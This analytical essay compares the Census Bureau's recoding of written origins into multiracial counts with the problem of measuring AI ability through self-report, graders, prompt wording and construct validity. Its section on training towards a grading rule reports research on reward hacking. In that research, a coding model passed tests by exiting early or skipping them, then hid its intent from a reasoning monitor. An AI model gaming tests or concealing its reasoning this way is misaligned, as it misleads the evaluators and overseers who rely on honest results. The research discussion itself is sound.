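Starr and Pao object to more than the size of the multiracial jump. They want the bureau to stop using written origins to recode race at all. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Federal race data record how people identify themselves.
2. Someone who ticks only White has identified as White and nothing else.
3. By coding the origin written under the box, the bureau can add a race that the person did not tick.
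4. The multiracial count therefore includes people who did not identify as multiracial, and so departs from the bureau's own definition of race.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but each of them needs some qualification.

### How far race data rest on self-identification

For most of the census's history, officials decided people's race, usually by looking at them. In 1930 their instructions included the "one-drop" rule, which classified anyone with any African ancestry as Black. Self-identification replaced this practice when the bureau began mailing forms to households. Jensen and Jones date the change to 1960, while a 1995 National Academies report dates the reliance on self-identification to 1970.

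The federal standards changed later. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 1977 standards put people of mixed race in the category that best matched how their community saw them. The 1997 standards preferred self-identification but allowed observation where it was more practical. In 1994, three years before that change, the bureau said that its data reflected people's own choice of "the race with which they most closely identify".

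Starr and Pao rely on that statement, but it dates from a time when people could choose only one race. Taken literally, it would rule out every multiracial answer, even from someone who ticked two boxes. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About the Topic of Race*, last revised in April 2026, provides better support. It still bases race on self-identification and adds that the bureau does not tell people which boxes to mark or what heritage to write in.

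The same page also offers the bureau a partial defence, because it reproduces the 1997 definitions, which describe every race group by descent. The White category, for example, is for people descended from the first inhabitants of Europe, the Middle East or North Africa. People choose their own category, but the categories are defined by origin, so the bureau can reasonably argue that origins are relevant to race.

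However, some of the recoding fails even by those definitions. The Black category is for people with origins in the Black racial groups of Africa, which most White South Africans do not have. Until the 2024 standards dropped the condition, the American Indian category required tribal affiliation or community attachment as well as ancestry, and writing "Cherokee" under the White box does not establish affiliation or attachment. In these cases the bureau's rule can be wrong about ancestry as well as identity.

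### Whether a tick outranks a written word

The most serious objection to the argument is that the write-in response is also the respondent's own words. If someone ticks White and writes "Argentinean", a count based only on the tick ignores the second answer. Under the bureau's guidance, people may express their racial identities by ticking boxes, writing in the spaces provided, or both. The U.S. Census Bureau explained that in 2020 its specialists "coded what they saw".

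The 2010 rules didn't always preserve what people wrote, either. They could drop "Cuban" from a line that also named two Asian groups, so going back to them would not restore pure self-identification.

The objection works well for some answers. If someone ticks White and writes "German and Black", the bureau hardly has to interpret the answer, because "Black" names a race. But "Argentinean" names a nationality, and many Argentineans consider themselves White. To get a second race from it, the bureau has to apply its own rule, which the respondent never saw.

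The form's wording also matters. The instructions were to tick boxes "AND print origins", so someone who ticked White and wrote "Argentinean" may simply have been following them. The bureau removed "origin" from the write-in instruction for the Hispanic question because the term means different things to different people, yet in the same revision it added the word to the instruction for Some Other Race. The 2010 form also included a note that Hispanic origins are not races, as Ventura and Flores point out, and the 2020 form repeated it. A person who had just read that note could write "Mexican" under White without meaning to name a second race.

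A ticked box can also misstate how someone identifies. In 1970 the question on Hispanic origin offered "Central or South American" as an answer, and the bureau seems to have counted too many Hispanics because people in the central and southern United States thought it meant them. Their ticks were self-reports that did not match their identity. The standard is therefore the identity itself, and both the tick and the write-in are evidence of it. The tick is usually better evidence, because the boxes list races and the write-in lines are for origins. Still, some people who ticked White and wrote "Mexican" may have meant that they were both, since the race question had no Hispanic box.

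The 2024 standards tend to give more weight to the box a person ticks than to what they write in. The Office of Management and Budget treats a single selection as a complete answer and describes nationality as only one of several components of identity. When agencies code write-in responses, they must make the results as comparable as possible with those from forms that have no write-in lines. The 2020 rule would be hard to reconcile with that requirement, since the same person could be counted as White on a form with only boxes and as multiracial on the census. The requirement may not last, though. Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) reports that the administration has been reconsidering the 2024 changes.

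### What the added category means

The bureau adds a category the person did not tick, but in most cases it is Some Other Race, which means only that part of the answer fell outside the five federal groups. Someone coded as White and Some Other Race has not been assigned any particular second race. The misleading step comes later, when the published tables count this leftover category as a race and the person as multiracial.

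The Census Bureau also produces a modified file that can be compared with other federal datasets, most of which have no Some Other Race category. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *MARC File* (2025) explains that when someone has two or more races and one is Some Other Race, the bureau removes that category from the person's record in this file. A person who ticked White and wrote "Argentinean" is then counted as White alone again. So is a person who deliberately ticked both White and Some Other Race, which means the file undoes unwanted recoding but also overrides some people's choices.

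In UT News' *Census Bureau's Proposal Threatens Integrity of Race and Ethnicity Data* (2023), Ricardo Lowe, a former census employee, gives the example of a Hispanic person who writes "Panamanian" under Black. The bureau counts that person as Black and Some Other Race, so studies of disparities that use the "Black alone" figures will leave them out. Lowe argues that such involuntary recoding can be seen as a violation of self-identification.

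Starr and Pao describe a second problem, which affects civil rights enforcement. Under guidance that the Office of Management and Budget issued in 2000 and withdrew in 2024, federal agencies counted people recorded as White and one minority race as members of the minority. A White South African who ticked only White could be coded as Black and White, and then counted as Black for legal purposes.

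The argument against the recoding is therefore strong for people who consider themselves one race and wrote an origin because the form asked for it. But it fails for people who used the line to name a second identity, and nobody knows how many people are in each group.

### Ancestry and identity

Ancestry is where a person's ancestors came from, and identity is which group the person feels part of. Starr and Pao note that people may write down a distant ancestor, or a tiny percentage from a DNA test, that plays no part in how they see themselves. If ancestry alone made people multiracial and everyone knew their family tree going back centuries, the multiracial population would be enormous and the category would mean very little.

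Identity can also fade while ancestry stays the same. Some descendants of Latin American immigrants stop calling themselves Hispanic, a change that sociologists call ethnic attrition and that a count based on ancestry cannot detect.

The bureau argues that more detail gives a more accurate picture. Jensen and Jones, who work there, write that the extra lines and better coding let people "better report their complete heritages". This is clearly right for some purposes, since the bureau could not have published a count of Lebanese or Brazilian Americans from ticked boxes. But heritage is ancestry, and more information about ancestry does not by itself make the count of multiracial identities more accurate. The bureau could publish the detailed origins without using them to change the race people ticked, which is close to what Starr and Pao recommend.

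The U.S. Census Bureau also makes a stronger claim, that the new method shows how people "prefer to self-identify". Interviewers could test this by asking people who ticked White and wrote "Mexican" whether they consider themselves multiracial. The answers would show how often the recoding matches identity. The follow-up interviews in the 2015 trial had a similar purpose, since a Bureau presentation lists them as a way "to measure accuracy". In 2023, the National Academies panel recommended this kind of check when it called for asking people what they meant by their write-in responses.

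Even an interviewer might not find one fixed answer. Ventura and Flores cite research on the 2010 Mexican census, in which a slight change in wording more than doubled the number of people who identified as Indigenous. Perhaps neither wording was wrong, because people's sense of belonging to a group can depend on how the group is described.

Self-identification is also the wrong measure for some questions. Jensen and Jones cite studies in which wages, education and health vary with skin tone, even among people of the same race. Discrimination depends partly on how others see a person. Some members of the public told the Office of Management and Budget that an observer's judgement measures a different concept from self-identification, and that it can be useful for studying discrimination. Starr and Pao distinguish mixed ancestry, mixed self-identification and being seen by others as mixed.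 The bureau presents its multiracial count as a measure of self-identification, so the count should be judged by how well it reflects the way people identify themselves.

### What models report about their own ability

If a woman says that she identifies as White and Native American, there is little further evidence anyone could ask for, but if she says that she can read Portuguese, we can test her claim by giving her a page to read. Claims about ability can be tested whether the subject is a person or a machine. NAEP, the American school assessment, gives students passages to read instead of asking them how well they read.

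Models' predictions of their own success are somewhat informative. Researchers distinguish between the calibration of these predictions and their discrimination. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on 70% of the tasks it gives a 70% chance of success. It discriminates well if it gives higher chances to the tasks it will pass than to those it will fail. A model that passes 70% of a test and predicts 70% for every task is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions are useless for choosing which tasks to give it.

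In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They also trained models to predict, before attempting a question, whether they knew the answer. The predictions were fairly good, but less well calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of task.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether later models could predict their own success on tasks. All of them were overconfident, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would complete. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, except among Anthropic's Claude models. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they progressed. After experiencing failures, some models lowered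 their estimates and made better decisions about which tasks to accept, while others did not.

Both studies had to grade the models' work to check the models' predictions. A model's forecast can help a user decide whether to trust it with a job, but if the forecast and the result differ, the result is the measure of its ability. Developers can also train a model to sound more modest or more confident without changing how well it does the task. The model's statements about itself are the work to be graded only when the ability being measured is judging its own limits.

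### Reading an answer and judging an ability

An answer on a test is not a self-description. A model that writes "12" under a sum has made no claim about its skill in arithmetic, and the grader has to decide whether 12 is right. But a grader can misread what the model wrote, just as the bureau can misread a form. Four difficult cases show how far the comparison with the census goes:

| Case | Did the grader read the response correctly? | What is wrong with the mark? |
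|---|---|---|
| **Right answer in a form the grader can't read** | no | too low |
| **Right answer from wrong reasoning** | yes | too high |
| **Forbidden shortcut that passes the tests** | yes | shows little about the intended skill |
| **Wrong answer because of a weak prompt** | yes | too low |

An answer that the grader cannot read is the closest match to the census, where the bureau also lost part of what some people wrote. Anyone can see the mistake by comparing the response with what the grader extracted from it, without needing a theory of mathematical ability.

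Even when a grader reads an answer correctly, the mark can overstate a pupil's ability if the answer came from wrong reasoning. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, but the same method turns 12/24 into 1/4, which is wrong. Using many varied problems reduces this error because a bad method will fail on most of them. The census doesn't have this problem because it records how people identify, whatever their reasons. If a man identifies as Native American because of a false family story, his answer is still an accurate report of his identity.

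When a model takes a forbidden shortcut, the grader's reading is again correct, and the dispute is over what the result shows. METR could describe exactly what GPT-5.6 Sol did in the runs where it cheated and still not know whether the model could have solved those tasks honestly.

A weak prompt can make a model fail at something it can do, but wording can also lead a model to a correct answer it would usually miss. Faghih and colleagues looked for questions on which the benchmark's own wording gave the opposite result from most equivalent wordings. For the median model, this happened on 15.3% of questions on the misconceptions test and 11.3% on the general knowledge test, with errors in both directions. An evaluator who studied only the official wording would therefore sometimes credit a model with knowledge that it usually fails to show.

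Rewording a question can also change census answers, but it may do so by changing how people see themselves in that moment, so both counts may be correct. A reworded arithmetic problem still has the same correct answer. The two fields are therefore comparable in how responses are interpreted, but not in what the responses are meant to reveal.

### What evaluators use instead

Without self-report, AI evaluators need another standard, and every option has weaknesses. They usually use an answer key or, for programming, a set of tests that run the model's code. These fix the standard in advance and let others repeat the scoring. But answer keys contain errors, and tests check only what their writers thought of. The flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified rejected working code for both reasons.

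When an answer key looks wrong, people turn to what the task's author meant. OpenAI's reviewers could call a test flawed only because they had some idea of the task beyond the test. The author's intent also explains why a shortcut can be cheating even if every test passes. But intent is often unwritten and sometimes unclear. Where a WorkBench prompt used "more than" and the key was based on "less than", no one could tell from the mismatch alone which the author had meant, so a model should not lose marks for failing to guess.

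For the question of what a model can do at all, the natural standard is its best performance under good elicitation. But "can do" has more than one meaning. Faghih and colleagues define a question's accessibility, *A*, as the probability that the model answers it correctly when someone picks one of its equivalent wordings at random. If a user tries *k* different wordings, then

chance of at least one right answer = 1 − (1 − *A*)^*k*

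chance that all *k* answers are right = *A*^*k*

Averaging these over all the questions gives two scores for the same model. Take two invented models, one with a 60% chance on every question, the other always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the rest:

| | One wording | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| **60% chance on every question** | 60% | 99% | 8% |
| **Certain on 60% of questions** | 60% | 60% | 60% |

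The two models would rank equally on an ordinary benchmark. Someone who can check the answers and try again should prefer the first model, while someone who needs to rely on every answer should prefer the second.

Such trade-offs are common. Faghih and colleagues found 118 pairs of models whose average accessibility differed by no more than 2 points. In about half of these pairs, one model more often got at least one of five wordings right, while the other more often got all five right. On a test of software tool use, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini scored 9.6 points higher than a small Qwen model when all five had to be right, but 6.8 points lower when one was enough.

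A change that barely affects a model's average score can also alter which questions it can answer. When the researchers switched on the reasoning mode of Qwen3 models, average accuracy on general knowledge fell by only 3 points. But 25% of the questions became more accessible, 32% became less accessible, and the share that the models answered correctly under every wording fell by 10.9 points.

Another weakness of best performance as a standard is that nobody can prove they have found it, since a better prompt may always exist. A good result shows that a model can do at least this much, provided that the prompt did not solve the task for it, but a poor result may only mean that the tester stopped trying new prompts too soon.

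The remaining candidate for a standard is performance on real work. If the models that score higher on a benchmark also do better at the job it imitates, the score is useful even if nobody agrees on what "ability" means. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. It passed the projects' own tests on 38% of them, but none of its work was good enough to add to the project as it stood, often because of missing tests or documentation or poor code quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now an old model, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones. Only a comparison with real work can reveal this kind of gap between passing tests and producing usable work. But such comparisons are slow and expensive, and they depend on someone's judgement of what counts as good work.

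### Construct validity

Psychologists have dealt with this problem for decades, because they cannot observe intelligence or reading ability directly either. They call such a quality a construct, and a test has construct validity if its scores reflect the construct. No single result establishes this, so researchers check whether the tasks cover the whole ability, whether the scores agree with other measures of it, and whether the scores stay the same when something that should not matter changes, such as the layout of an answer.

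Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to AI in *Measuring what Matters*. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found weaknesses in how researchers defined what they were measuring, chose the tasks and scored the results. Many of the benchmarks were meant to measure broad qualities, such as reasoning, that have no agreed definition. Only 16% of the studies used statistical tests to compare models.

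A score can be valid for one claim and not for another. Qwen3-8B's very low score under the strict mathematics grader was a reasonable measure of how often the model gave a right answer in the requested format, but a very poor measure of its mathematical ability.

The multiracial count is a fair count of people whose ticked boxes and written origins fall into two or more of the bureau's categories, but a much weaker measure of how many people consider themselves multiracial.

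### Training models towards a grading rule

A developer can also change a model to suit the grader. Reinforcement learning can do this because the model learns to repeat whatever the grader rewards. The model gets better at the work if the grader rewards only good work, but it may learn to produce bad work instead if some of that also earns the reward, particularly if it is easier.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that OpenAI was training to write software. The model found ways to pass its tests without solving the problem, such as making the program exit before all the tests had run, or raising a signal that caused the testing software to skip them. It often stated its intention to cheat in its written reasoning, so the researchers tried adding a penalty whenever a second model spotted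 such a plan there. Under strong pressure from this penalty, the first model kept cheating but learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning.

A model can fit its grader without cheating. The training that shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning raised its score under the strict grader mostly by teaching it to put its answers where that grader checked for them.

This complicates the two-by-two table. Holding the method fixed normally isolates the real change, but if developers have trained the newer model on that method, its score can rise without any improvement in the ability the test is meant to measure. Researchers can check for this by scoring both models with a grader that was not used in training. If the gain appears only under the training grader, the model has probably adapted to the way that grader scores answers. For instance, Qwen3-8B's score rose sharply under the strict grader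 but fell slightly under Math-Verify.

Census categories can also influence how people identify. Ventura and Flores mention that the 1980 census, the first to ask every household about Hispanic origin, came with a media campaign promoting the idea of a single Hispanic group. At the time, Mexicans, Puerto Ricans and Cubans did not necessarily see themselves as one group. If the campaign persuaded some of them that they were Hispanic, then a higher count was correct, because the question records identity and their identity had changed. But if a model learns to satisfy a mathematics grader without getting better at mathematics, its higher score is an error, because its ability has not changed.
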